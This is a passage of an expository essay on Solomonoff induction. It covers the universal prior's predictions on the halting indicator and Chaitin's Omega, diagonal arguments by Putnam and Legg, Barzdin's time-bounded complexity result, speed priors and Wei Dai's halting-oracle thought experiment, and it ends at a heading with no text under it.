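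What happens with the coin flips, which do not come from a halting problem, can also happen with a halting indicator for a suitable numbering. A short construction shows this by producing the sequence with an algorithm that starts with all zeros and sometimes changes a 0 to a 1, but never changes it back.

Let x be the string of bits so far. Some program writes x and then zeros for ever, so M gives x followed by any number of zeros more than some fixed positive value. Suppose this value is 1/1,000. The algorithm puts 11 zeros after x and approximates M from below. It makes changes in the following order:

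- When the approximate value of x with 11 zeros passes 1/1,000, it changes the eleventh zero to a 1.
- When the value of x with 10 zeros passes 2/1,000, it changes the tenth.
- When the value of x with 9 zeros passes 4/1,000, it changes the ninth, and it carries on in this way, doubling the threshold each time.

The condition for the first change is certain to be met. The eleventh change would require a value above 1,024/1,000, which is impossible, so the algorithm makes between one and ten changes. Suppose it makes three, so that x is followed by eight zeros and then 111. Because the third change happened, x with nine zeros has a value above 4/1,000. The fourth change never happened, so x with eight zeros has a value of at most 8/1,000. The ratio of these values is above one half, so after the eight zeros M gives another 0 a probability above one half, but the actual bit is 1.

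The algorithm repeats this forever with new runs of zeros, making each run long enough for its own starting value. If an earlier bit changes after a run has started, x changes too, so the algorithm abandons the run and starts another one further along. Each earlier bit changes at most once, so the algorithm can calculate in advance how many fresh starts it could need and leave enough room for them.

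We can let the program at position n carry out the construction and halt if the algorithm changes bit n, so each bit of the resulting sequence records whether a program halts. We can also place all other programs, one at a time, between the runs. Their bits also change at most once, so the algorithm can handle them like any other earlier bits. The sequence is then the halting indicator for a complete numbering of programs, and M gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often. If the thresholds rise by 1% each time instead of doubling, and the runs are correspondingly longer, this probability exceeds 99%.

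Normalisation does not prevent these errors, since M_norm gives the wrong bit at least as much probability as M does. The errors must be very rare, because each adds at least one bit to the total loss, which is only logarithmic. All the errors occur at ones, which the partially computable rule predicts correctly. This confirms the suspicion of Lattimore and colleagues that M_norm need not learn a partially computable rule, even one that makes infinitely many predictions and is never wrong.

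The construction depends on a numbering designed around M, with long runs of neighbouring positions reserved for the construction's own programs. Listing programs by length does not reserve positions in this way, so the argument leaves open whether, under that ordering, M's errors on the halting indicator tend to zero or rare large errors continue for ever.

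## Uncomputable sequences the prior cannot predict

M loses only about log₂ n bits on the first n bits of the halting indicator, although no program outputs that sequence. On other uncomputable sequences, M loses a full bit at every position, even though some of them have definitions as short as the halting indicator's. The best-known example is Chaitin's Ω, which encodes the same halting information in far fewer bits.

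### The halting probability

Feed fair coin flips to a universal machine for self-delimiting programs. The machine reads flips until they form a complete program and then runs it. Chaitin's halting probability, Ω (Omega), is the probability that the machine eventually halts. Gregory Chaitin introduced it in the 1970s. A program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

Ω = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

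where the sum runs over all programs that halt. Ω lies between 0 and 1, and its binary digits form an infinite sequence. The digits depend on the choice of universal machine, but the results below hold for all of them.

A program can approximate Ω from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a total whenever a program p halts. Suppose we know that the first four binary digits of Ω are 1011. Then Ω is at least 11/16, or 0.6875, and less than 12/16, or 0.75. Once the total reaches 0.6875, any program of four bits or fewer that is still running will never halt, because halting would add at least 1/16 and push the total to 0.75 or more, which is above Ω.

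The first n digits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt. The number of halting programs served the same purpose for the halting indicator, but each list of programs needed its own count. The digits of Ω form a single sequence that works for all lengths, with each further digit covering programs one bit longer.

The first 20 digits of Ω therefore determine which programs of up to 20 bits halt. If we list bit strings by length, the halting indicator spreads this information over about two million positions. M's loss is about 20 bits in both cases, plus smaller terms and a constant. This averages about one bit per position for Ω and one bit per 100,000 positions for the indicator.

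Ω is limit computable, like the halting indicator, because the digits of the running total eventually settle. But each guess for the halting indicator changes at most once, while the nth digit of the running total can change up to 2^n − 1 times. A digit can go back and forth as the total rises, for example when 0.0111 becomes 0.1000.

### Why no program can compress Omega

The prefix complexity of the first n digits of Ω is at least n − c, for some constant c. The shortest program for these digits can be extended with instructions that use them to find every halting program of up to n bits. The extended program runs all of these and outputs the first string that none of them outputs. No program of n bits or fewer outputs that string, so the extended program must be longer than n bits. The added instructions have a fixed length c, so the program for the digits must be longer than n − c bits.

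This does not yet limit how well M predicts Ω, because −log₂ M(x) can be smaller than K(x). A gambling example explains the missing step. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets all their money on each bit at even odds, dividing it between 0 and 1 according to M's predictions and losing whatever share M assigns to neither. After a string x of n bits, the gambler has 2^n · M(x) dollars.

Suppose the gambler's money passes 2^k dollars somewhere along Ω. On fair coin flips, this happens with probability at most 2^(−k). A program that contains k can list the strings on which it happens by approximating M from below. Because these strings are so rare, the program can give each one a code k bits shorter than the string. Storing k takes about 2 log₂ k bits, so for k = 100 the net saving is about 87 bits, minus a constant. For a large enough k, the first n bits of Ω would, for some n, have a program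 shorter than n − c bits, which is impossible.

The gambler's winnings on Ω therefore never exceed some fixed amount, and M's loss on the first n digits is at least n minus a constant. Because M dominates the fair-coin measure, its loss is also at most n plus a constant. M's total loss on Ω is thus within a constant of the loss of a predictor that always assigns probability one half.

Gács uses bets like these to explain when a single outcome should arouse suspicion. In an example he credits to Levin, a ruling party's vote shares in 30 consecutive elections all begin with 0.99, and in every second election the next digit comes from π. A bet on exactly this pattern would have multiplied the stake by 10^15, but nobody would have thought of it in advance. A bet divided among all patterns, with more money on those with short descriptions, wins the same amount up to a constant factor. On Ω, such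 bets can win only a bounded amount. No total computable rule can therefore fix infinitely many digits of Ω, since betting on those digits would win without limit, and so the 2011 theorem on partial patterns does not apply to Ω.

M can learn a sequence that looks irregular if a program generates it. Vitányi notes in *Randomness* that statistical surveys of the digits of π have found no significant deviation from randomness, although a short program writes them. M therefore learns the digits of π, but it cannot learn those of Ω, which no program computes.

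A bound on the total loss leaves open whether the predictions for Ω converge to one half, and Hutter and Muchnik found that convergence can fail on random sequences. The gambler argument also covers only plain M, because no program can approximate M_norm from below. M_norm's loss on Ω is at most M's and could be lower. We can use M_norm's own predictions to build a sequence on which it certainly fails.

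### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal method of inference. In Sterkenburg's restatement, the method should eventually predict every computable sequence and should itself be computable. No method can meet both conditions. If a predictor is computable, a program can compute its probabilities and at each step write a bit to which the predictor gives probability at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every position.

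For example, Laplace's rule gives the next bit probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after k ones in n bits. We write 0 whenever 0 and 1 are equally likely.

| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of 1 | Bit we write |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

Laplace's rule predicts the alternating sequence poorly. Its total loss over 100 bits is about 103 bits, while M's is at most 20 bits if a 20-bit program outputs the sequence.

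Putnam's argument does not produce a computable sequence that defeats M, because M's predictions are uncomputable. M meets the first condition but not the second. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same argument to prove that M is uncomputable. If a program could compute M, another program could generate the sequence that defeats M. M's total loss on that sequence would be finite, because the sequence would be computable, but also infinite, because M would lose at least one bit at every position.

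### The sequence built against the prior

The construction works for any predictor. Leike (2016) gives the general version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, credits it to Shane Legg, and concludes that no learning method can learn to predict everything. For M_norm, each bit of the sequence is the one to which M_norm gives probability at most one half, or 0 if there is a tie.

M_norm gives the first n bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), so its total log loss on them is at least n bits. Plain M never gives a string more probability than M_norm does, so its loss is at least as large. A predictor that always guesses the bit with the higher probability under M_norm is wrong every time, except perhaps at ties. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

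M_norm's predictions converge to one half, though. As with the adversary who chose every second bit, dominance over the fair coin limits M_norm's total loss to one bit per position plus a constant for the whole sequence. Its predictions therefore approach those for fair coin flips, even though the definition fixes every bit.

The sequence is also random by the usual tests. M gives each prefix of length n at most 2^(−n), and M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, so every prefix has a complexity of at least n minus a constant, as with Ω. Computable predictors do no better than M here. If one had a loss that fell further and further below n, M's loss would also fall below n by dominance, but M's loss is always at least n. The sequence therefore shows a limit on M but gives no reason to replace M with a computable method.

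The sequence is limit computable, as M_norm's predictions are, except that at an exact tie, successive estimates of a probability could move back and forth across one half forever. We can avoid this by letting the chosen bit's probability exceed one half by up to 1/8 at the first position, 1/16 at the second, 1/32 at the third, and so on. At each position, an algorithm keeps its current guess until the estimated probability of the guessed bit rises above the allowed value, and then switches to the other bit. It switches only finitely often because the estimates converge. This allowance reduces M_norm's log loss by less than one bit over the whole sequence.

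M therefore escapes Putnam's conclusion about computable sequences, but a limit computable sequence still defeats it. M also cannot be the best of all predictors that a program can approximate from below, which is a weaker requirement than full computability. This is because M's own predictions do not belong to that class, as Sterkenburg proves with another diagonal argument.

Suppose a program could approximate M's predictions from below. Another program could then write ones until the approximate probability of another 1 passed one half. This must eventually happen, because M learns the sequence of all ones. The program would then write a 0, return to writing ones, and repeat this forever. Its output would be computable, but M would give less than one half to each of infinitely many zeros, which contradicts M learning every computable sequence. With the real M, an estimate above one half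 can fall again, so a program can't tell when to write the 0.

Given access to the halting indicator, Putnam's construction would produce a sequence that defeats even a stronger predictor with the same access. Sterkenburg points out that these two diagonal arguments also rule out a universal predictor at every higher level of computability.

### A coin with an uncomputable bias

M handles some uncomputable sources much better. One is the coin in Garrabrant's question, which lands on 1 with an uncomputable probability r. As noted earlier, comparing M with Laplace's rule shows that M's expected extra loss over n flips is at most about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. If r is close to 0.3, a predictor that uses the exact value of r loses about 881,000 bits over a million flips, and Laplace's rule loses only about 9 more.

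The comparison works for every r because Laplace's rule makes the same predictions as a mixture that gives equal weight to every bias between 0 and 1. A string of n flips with k ones has the probability

1 / ((n + 1) · C(n, k))

under this mixture, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. The formula contains only whole numbers, so the mixture is computable even though most of the biases in it are not. M therefore loses at most a constant more than the mixture, whatever r is.

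The factor of one half in the extra loss comes from how accurately the bias can be estimated from the flips. After n flips, the share of ones is typically within about 1/√n of r, so only about √n different biases can be told apart. Specifying one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for a million flips. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives an extra loss that grows as ½ log₂ n bits per parameter for nearly all families of sources with adjustable parameters.

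This is enough for M_norm to learn the bias on average. Suppose M's loss exceeds the mixture's by at most 20 bits, so the total excess over a million flips is at most about 29 bits. The squared differences between M_norm's predictions and r then have an expected sum of at most about 10. On average, at most about 1,000 of the million predictions can be wrong by 0.1 or more. Leike reaches a similar conclusion, that the average error tends to zero, but doesn't give a rate. The error tends to zero because M dominates the coin for every rational bias, and there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to r.

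Convergence to r at every step would follow if the total excess of Laplace's rule were finite, as one reply to *Two questions about Solomonoff induction* suggested, but the excess keeps growing. Leike shows how rare errors can then continue forever. In Leike's example, a predictor for the sequence of all ones is certain of every bit except at rare positions, where it gives a 1 probability 1/2. If those positions are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it loses only 6 bits over a million bits, but its predictions never converge. The example does not settle whether M behaves this way on the coin, which still appears to be an open question.

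Another reply suggested that the best hypotheses would use a computable approximation to r that gets more accurate as the number of flips grows. This can give a sharper upper limit on M's excess loss. The first ½ log₂ n binary digits of r are accurate enough for n flips, so M's expected excess is at most the prefix complexity of those digits plus a constant. If the digits of r are the halting indicator, this complexity grows only like the logarithm of the number of digits, so the excess is at most of order log log n. If r is Ω, its digits do not compress, so the limit is no better than the one from the mixture.

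Leike adds that M gives probability zero to the share of ones tending to r. That is correct if r is not limit computable, but not if r is Ω. A program can write longer and longer blocks in which the share of ones follows the running total for Ω. The share of ones in its output then tends to Ω, and M gives this output a positive probability because it is computable.

### How fast the complexity of the prefixes grows

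How well M does on a sequence depends on the prefix complexity of its first n bits and on how fast this grows with n. If x is a string of n bits, then, up to a constant on each side,

K(x) − K(n) ≤ −log₂ M(x) ≤ K(x).

The right-hand inequality is the familiar one between M(x) and 2^(−K(x)). The left-hand one holds because the M-values of all n-bit strings sum to at most 1. A program given n can therefore assign each string a code of about −log₂ M(x) bits, and specifying n takes another K(n) bits. For n near a million, that is about 31 bits in the code used earlier, so over long sequences M's loss and the prefix complexity are nearly the same.

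If the loss stops growing, the sequence is computable, and M's predictions converge to certainty. If the loss keeps growing but its ratio to n tends to zero, the average error still tends to zero. If the loss stays close to n, M does no better overall than a coin flip. Leike's summary of learning results also separates linear from slower growth in loss, according to whether the learner's probability for the data falls exponentially or more slowly.

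The length of a sequence's definition tells us little about which of these cases applies.

| Sequence | M's loss on the first n bits, up to smaller terms |
|---|---|
| A million coin flips, then 0101… forever | stops growing at about a million |
| Halting indicator, programs listed by length | log₂ n |
| Digits of Ω at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, …, zeros elsewhere | log₂ n |
| Digits of Ω at odd positions, zeros at even ones | n/2 |
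| Ω | n |
| The sequence built against M_norm | n |

The first sequence almost certainly needs a definition about a million bits long, because the definition must include the result of every flip. M still predicts the sequence almost perfectly soon after the flips end. Ω can be defined in one sentence, but M never learns to predict its digits. Spreading those digits out among zeros makes the definition longer but cuts M's loss on the first million bits from about a million to about 20.

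The prior cannot predict these sequences because a sequence can have a short definition even if no program computes it. For example, the rule "the next bit is the one to which M_norm gives probability at most one half" defines exactly one sequence, but no program can compute that sequence. M sums only over programs that output the bits seen so far, so the definition adds nothing to the sum. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that short definitions should count even when they are uncomputable.

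The complexity of the prefixes determines the total loss, but not how that loss is distributed across positions. Suppose a sequence has the digits of Ω at the odd positions and zeros at the even ones. M loses half a bit per position on average, about as much as a predictor that always gives the correct bit a probability of 0.7, but M_norm still learns to predict the zeros.

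## The computation that confident prediction takes

M's loss on the halting indicator measures surprise in bits, not computation, because M includes every program that writes the observed bits, however many steps it takes. The programs that hold M's loss down to about log₂ n bits store little more than a count of how many of the first n programs halt, but they have to simulate those programs until the slowest halting one finishes.

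In the list of 16 toy programs, that wait was 65,000 steps. For a real list, let B(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting program among the first n takes. B is a version of the busy beaver function, named after a contest to find the small program that runs longest before halting.

B(n) is finite for every n, but no program can compute it or any function that stays above it. If a computable f(n) were at least B(n) for every n, we could solve the halting problem by running the nth program for f(n) steps, because a program still running after that would never halt. When we list programs by length, B eventually exceeds every computable function and stays above it. For any computable f that never decreases, a program can store a number j, compute f(2^j), count up to that number and halt. Storing j takes only about 2 log₂ j bits, so for large j the program comes earlier in the list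 than position 2^(j−1). Since it runs for more than f(2^j) steps, B(n) is greater than f(n) for every n from 2^(j−1) to 2^j.

We can find B(n) from the count by running all n programs until that many have halted. We can also find the count from any number at least as large as B(n), by running the programs for that many steps. Describing a sufficient time limit therefore takes at least about log₂ n bits, much like describing the count. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes more generally that the shortest programs for some enumerable strings run more slowly than any computable bound allows.

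### Descriptions with a deadline

The second half of Barzdin's 1968 result is about programs with a time limit. Daylight and colleagues state it for one enumerable set. For every computable time limit t there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all n, any program that receives n and writes the first n bits of the set's indicator within t(n) steps is at least c·n bits long. The set is the same for every time limit, though c depends on t. Without a time limit, log₂ n bits plus a constant are enough.

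We can build such a set by reserving some positions for each possible time limit. List all the programs that might compute one, and call them t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. Start with zeros everywhere. For t₃, reserve 128 of the 1,024 positions from 1,024 to 2,047, and treat each later doubling of the positions in the same way. The construction then has three steps:

- Compute t₃(n) for each of the 2,048 values of n from 2,048 to 4,095.
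- For each n, run every program shorter than 116 bits for t₃(n) steps and record what it writes at the reserved positions.
- Fill the reserved positions with a pattern that none of these programs wrote.

Such a pattern exists because the programs can output fewer than 2^11 · 2^116 = 2^127 patterns, while 128 positions allow 2^128. With this pattern in place, no program shorter than 116 bits can output the first n bits within t₃(n) steps, for any n in that range. At later doublings, the minimum length is about n/32 or more. We reserve half as many positions for t₄, a quarter as many for t₅, and so on, so there is room for every time limit. Each bit changes at most once, from 0 to 1, so a program can list the positions of the ones. If t₃ never halts on some n, the reserved positions may stay at zero, but then t₃ is not a time limit.

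The halting indicator has the same property when we list programs by length. As with Gács's sequence, we can turn the question of whether n is in Barzdin's set into the question of whether a particular program halts, and that program's position in the list is at most a constant times n. A short, fast description of the halting indicator would therefore give one of Barzdin's set, but no such description exists.

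This also shows that the share of late halters, the programs that halt after a time limit has passed, does not fall to zero even if the limit grows with n, however fast. If it did, the number of bits per position needed to store the list of late halters would also fall to zero, and a fast program could write the indicator from that list. So the list's growth in proportion to n does not depend on fixing the limit at 10^10 steps.

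Some computable sequences are just as hard to describe when the program has a time limit. Daylight and colleagues prove that for every computable time limit, there are computable sequences whose first n bits can only be produced in time by programs of at least n/4 − log₂ n bits. For the first million bits, the program must be at least about 250,000 bits long. M's total loss on such a sequence is finite and could be a few hundred bits. The construction runs all the shorter programs up to the time limit, then chooses an output that none of them produced. This procedure has a short description but takes a number of steps exponential in n.

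### Why every computable predictor has linear loss

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compression program, so a limit on descriptions is also a limit on predictors. It gives each string an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is the probability the predictor assigns to the string. Suppose a predictor always gives the next bit a 3/4 probability of being 0. The string 0 gets the interval from 0 to 0.75, and 00 gets the part from 0 to 0.5625. The string 001 gets the last quarter of that part, from 0.421875 to 0.5625.

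To encode 001, we choose a binary fraction whose continuations all stay inside the interval for 001. The code 0111 works, since it covers the numbers from 0.4375 up to 0.5. A decoder that knows the predictor can recompute the intervals and recover 001. The code has 4 bits, and the predictor's loss on 001 is about 2.8 bits. In general, the code is at most two bits longer than the loss rounded up to a whole number.

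If the predictor is computable, so is the longest time the decoder can take over any string of n bits. (If the probabilities are not exact fractions, the decoder can use close approximations.) Barzdin's result therefore applies to the code, and on his set

loss on the first n bits ≥ c·n − constant.

Every computable predictor's loss therefore grows in proportion to n, while M's grows like log₂ n. A predictor with c = 1/1,000 loses about a million bits on the first 2^30 positions, compared with at most 43 bits plus a constant for M.

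The average error cannot tend to zero either. If it did, we could mix a small amount of coin flipping into the predictions to limit the loss from any single mistake. The loss per bit would then fall below any fixed value, contrary to Barzdin's result. For M, however, the average error on the same set tends to zero.

These limits also apply to M if we stop approximating it at a computable deadline. Suppose we run programs for t(n) steps and add up the weights of those that have written the first n bits of Barzdin's indicator. For any n, the totals for all n-bit strings add up to at most 1, so we can use them for coding too. The total for the indicator's first n bits is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−c·n). Ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 2^(−312) for c = 1/32 and n = 10,000, while M's true value is at least about 2^(−21), so the deadline excludes nearly all of M's weight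 on the string.

### How M's estimates change

Estimates of M(x) never fall, but M's predictions and the values of M_norm are only limit computable. Leike and Hutter show that no program can approximate them from above or from below. An estimate of a prediction can therefore still rise or fall, no matter how long it has been stable.

Suppose we have seen a string x and want the probability that the next bit is 0. We run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have written x and one more bit. In this invented example, four programs matter, and their weights are in units of 2^(−30).

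| Steps run | Program that has just written its next bit | Weight for 0 | Weight for 1 | Estimated probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 bits long, writes 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 27 bits long, writes 0 | 9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10^9 | 22 bits long, writes 1 | 9 | 256 | 0.03 |
| 10^15 | 20 bits long, writes 0 | 1,033 | 256 | 0.80 |

For almost all of the first 900 million steps, the estimate is 1, and every program that has written a next bit has written 0. Then a shorter program finishes and the estimate falls to 0.03. It stays there for much longer than it stayed at 1, and it is still wrong. The estimate can fall even though both weights only rise, because it depends on their ratio.

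The same thing happens at position 13 of the toy list. From step 900, only one counting program has correctly written the twelve earlier bits, and it predicts a 0. At step 65,000, a second one writes a 1, and the estimated probability of a 0 drops from 1 to one half.

We could safely stop the computation if we knew that the programs still running had too little weight to change the answer. But some of those programs will never write another bit, and no general method can identify all the ones that won't, so their weight stays in the undecided total. Leike and Hutter describe a limit computation as an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever we stop it.

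Their proof that no program can approximate M's predictions from below uses the sequence of repeated bits on which plain M fails. If such a program existed, we could build a lower semicomputable competitor that copies M's predictions at the odd positions and repeats each bit with certainty at the even ones. By dominance, the product of M's probabilities for the repeated bits would then stay above a positive constant. But on the sequence that Lattimore and colleagues constructed, infinitely many of these probabilities lie below some fixed number less than 1, so the product tends to zero. The same kind of competitor was not enough to prove that M_norm learns a partial pattern.

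Leike and Hutter also study a version of M that leaves out every program that writes only finitely many bits. This seems a natural way to deal with the missing probability, but it makes the prior harder to compute. For at least one universal machine, the values of this version are not even limit computable, so no program can compute successive approximations that converge to all of them. For example, a program might write one more zero each time it completes another task in an endless list, where any task might run for ever. To decide whether to include this program in the sum, we have to know whether it will complete every task. With the halting indicator, we could check any single task but not the whole list.

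### How long a general predictor must be

A computable predictor might still learn a large class of sequences, even though it can't learn all of them. Legg asks how simple such a predictor can be in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Here a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and guesses the next bit, with no limit on its running time. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

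Legg proves that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n. The proof extends Putnam's argument by keeping track of program lengths. For any predictor p, a program consisting of p and a few fixed instructions outputs a sequence that p fails to learn. This sequence is at most a constant more complex than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, so the complexity of p is at least n minus a constant.

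This limit is nearly exact, because a program can learn all these sequences if it stores one number, the count h of programs of up to n bits that write forever. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have written k + 1 bits. It then copies the next bit from one of those h whose output matches the data. For large k, only the programs that write forever reach k + 1 bits, so the predictions eventually become correct. The count is below 2^(n+1), and for n = 1,000 it takes about 1,021 bits to store. The same method solves the halting indicator, and again it may take a very long time.

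A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence made of a million arbitrary bits followed by zeros. Legg also finds a fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program writes within 2^n steps, at least from some n onwards. Any other computable limit could replace 2^n. A general predictor therefore needs to be long only to learn sequences that take longer than such a limit to compute, which few people would want to predict.

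For large n, a good predictor exists but no one can prove that it is good. Suppose that a consistent formal system could prove that some specific program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could search the system's proofs for one of this kind and then output the predictor. The search program needs only a description of the formal system and about log₂ n bits for n, so the predictor would be simpler than Legg's theorem allows. Legg estimates that reasonable formal systems have no such proofs beyond an n of around 1,000, but does not show how he made the estimate.

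M has a short definition and learns all computable sequences, which is possible only because M is not computable. Legg leaves the halting indicator out of the analysis, saying that no computable method can predict it. Under Legg's definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it is always right from some point on. A computable predictor that learned the halting indicator in this sense could be combined with the stored earlier bits to compute the whole sequence, which is impossible. But under this definition, a predictor that continues to be wrong about only one program in 100,000 also fails to learn the sequence.

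### Approximations that never agree

The standard answers to two common objections to Solomonoff induction conflict with each other. Supporters answer the objection that M depends on the choice of universal machine by saying that different versions of M almost surely converge on data from a computable source. They answer the objection that M is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations, but these approximations need not converge with one another.

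An approximation whose probabilities can all be computed to any required accuracy in finite time is a computable probability measure. By Putnam's argument, for each such measure p there is a computable sequence on which p gives every bit a probability of at most one half, and therefore gives the whole sequence probability zero. A different approximation q can include a program for that sequence among its hypotheses, and q then becomes almost certain of each next bit.

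Laplace's rule illustrates this, though it is much cruder than a serious approximation of M. On the alternating sequence, it gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2. Let q give half its initial weight to Laplace's rule and half to the program that alternates for ever. Laplace's rule gives the string 0101010101 a probability of 1/2,772, so after these ten bits q gives the correct next bit a probability of about 0.9998, while Laplace's rule gives it 1/2. As more alternating bits arrive, q's probability that the alternation will continue for ever tends to 1. Under Laplace's rule that probability is always 0, so in the limit their predictions for the rest of the sequence differ as much as two probability measures can.

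We could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero. But each approximation gives some computable sequence probability zero, so they would all rule out the same computable sequences before seeing any data. We would then lose M's main attraction, which is that it rules out no computable sequence. Another reply is that a person can hold M as their real prior and use approximations only to report its values. But a physical agent can act only on numbers it has computed, so it is hard to see what holding M would amount to.

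The estimates of an anytime algorithm for M approach M's value for any fixed string, so two such algorithms that use the same universal machine approach the same value. But the conflict arises when the answer has to be ready by a computable deadline.

Two methods for predicting the halting indicator can disagree at infinitely many positions if they use different time limits. Suppose one runs the nth program for s(n) steps and the other runs it for t(n) steps, where t grows much faster than s. Infinitely many programs halt after more than s(n) steps but before t(n), since a program can be written to count past s(n) and then stop. At each of these positions, the first method outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

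### Priors that charge for running time

M gives a program the same weight whether it takes a second or a billion years to run. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed a computable alternative that gives slow programs less weight. According to *The New AI*, this alternative assumes that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. The argument is that a machine with limited resources generates the data, so data that take longer to compute should be rarer.

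Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant with a simpler definition:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs p that write x, ℓ(p) is the length of p, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to write x. Each doubling of the running time halves a program's weight, just as one more bit of length does. Schmidhuber's own prior, S_Fast, is the same up to a constant factor, except that it replaces 2^(−ℓ(p)) with 2^(−2ℓ(p)), so that each bit of length counts twice.

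Speed priors predict well when a fast program outputs the data. Suppose a 20-bit program outputs a million alternating bits in about 2^20 (roughly a million) steps. M's loss is at most 20 bits, S_Kt's is at most about 40, and S_Fast's is at most about 60 plus a constant. Filan and colleagues show that for any sequence a program outputs in polynomial time, the number of errors either speed prior makes in the first n bits grows at most in proportion to log n. M makes only a bounded number of errors on such a sequence, but its predictions are uncomputable.

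For data from a random source, Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt also predicts well if a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. Their proof does not extend to S_Fast, because S_Fast counts each bit of program length twice. The bound on its excess loss can therefore grow in proportion to n, as it does for fair coin flips. In 2016 they suspected that S_Fast lacks this guarantee.

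These priors are computable but impractical. Filan and colleagues calculate them in phases. In phase i, a program of ℓ bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so each phase takes slightly more than twice as long as the one before. For a string of n bits, S_Fast needs about 2n phases. If n is 20, the calculation takes about 86 trillion steps, leaving out smaller terms. Their method for S_Kt needs about 2^(n+1) phases, because long programs carry more weight under this prior and the total weight not yet counted shrinks slowly. For the same 20 bits, it needs around two million phases, and the number of steps has more than 600,000 digits.

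These figures are worst-case upper bounds. On a sequence that some program outputs in polynomial time, S_Fast takes polynomial time to compute and S_Kt takes exponential time. But neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on all strings. Filan and colleagues prove this by adapting the diagonal argument for the uncomputability of M, with polynomial time in place of computability.

On the halting indicator, the time penalty removes the counting program's advantage. In the toy list, the correct count takes 5 bits and waiting 65,000 steps adds a penalty of 16, for a total of 21. Storing all 16 bits of the sequence takes 16 bits, and copying them out takes about 16 steps, which adds a penalty of 4, for a total of 20. Both totals leave out the fixed instructions. For long lists, the counting program's total exceeds the stored copy's by much more, because its time penalty is at least log₂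 B(n), which eventually exceeds n and every other computable function of n.

A speed prior can still use programs with a time limit and a stored list of exceptions. Suppose, as before, that 10,240 of the first 2^30 programs halt only after 10^10 steps. Storing these exceptions takes about 185,500 bits. Running every program up to the limit takes about 10^19 steps, which adds only 63 bits. S_Kt's loss on these 2^30 positions is therefore at most about 185,600 bits plus a constant, or about one bit for every 5,800 positions. By comparison, a coin flip loses over a billion bits, and M loses at most 43 bits plus a constant. Since S_Kt is computable, Barzdin's result means that its loss must keep growing in proportion to n.

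## Whether these failures call for a different method

M cannot learn the digits of Ω. It predicts most bits of the halting indicator but gives the whole sequence probability zero. Some critics think a good prior should give such sequences substantial weight because their definitions are short. Several researchers have proposed methods that include hypotheses that M lacks.

### A sealed box from aliens

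Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens offer to sell halting oracles, devices that correctly answer any question about whether a program halts. Nobody may open the devices, but scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and never find a mistake. Earth's fraud-detection AI, which uses a prior based on computable hypotheses, still concludes that halting oracles have zero probability and that the correct answers must be pure chance. Dai argues that people would not reason like this, so the prior fails to capture what we ordinarily mean by induction.

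The AI in the story is wrong about the answers, because M would not treat them as random. Suppose the scientists ask about randomly chosen programs of up to 100 bits. The first 100 digits of Ω determine all the answers, and M's sum includes programs that store these digits and compute each answer from them. In the code used earlier, it takes 114 bits to encode the digits and how many there are. M's expected total loss on the answers is therefore at most 114 bits plus a constant, no matter how many questions the scientists ask.

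M still gives probability zero to the box being right about every program. Laplace's rule has the same defect on a sequence of ones, since it gives probability zero to the ones continuing forever. Its loss after n ones is log₂(n + 1), about the same as M's loss on the first n bits of the halting indicator. If this defect counts against Laplace's rule, it should also count against M.

A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a way to use the box even so. If the box indicates that a program runs forever, the strategy predicts that the program won't halt at any step. Otherwise, it gives the program a small chance of halting at each step. This strategy is computable, so M's loss exceeds the strategy's by at most a constant. But the box helps M very little here, because whether a program halts within a given number of steps is computable, and M can learn all those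 answers without a box.

### Short definitions of improbable strings

*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai 2009) gives an argument that does not need aliens. A version of it uses "the first million-bit string to which M gives at most 2^(−1,000,000)". Such a string must exist, because the M-values of all 2^1,000,000 strings of this length add up to at most 1. The quoted definition has about 70 characters, or fewer than 600 bits at eight bits per character. If a string with a short definition should get a high weight, this one should get something like 2^(−600), which is far more than M gives it. Dai's own version works for any prior and uses a far smaller threshold.

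One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked why the string should get so much weight. Dai replied that some uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds the string and shows it to us. So the disagreement is partly about physics. If no such device is possible, the string could turn up only by luck, and M's tiny value is reasonable. But if we assign even a one-in-a-billion probability to such a device being possible, M's value is far too low.

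### A reply based on what reasoners can compute

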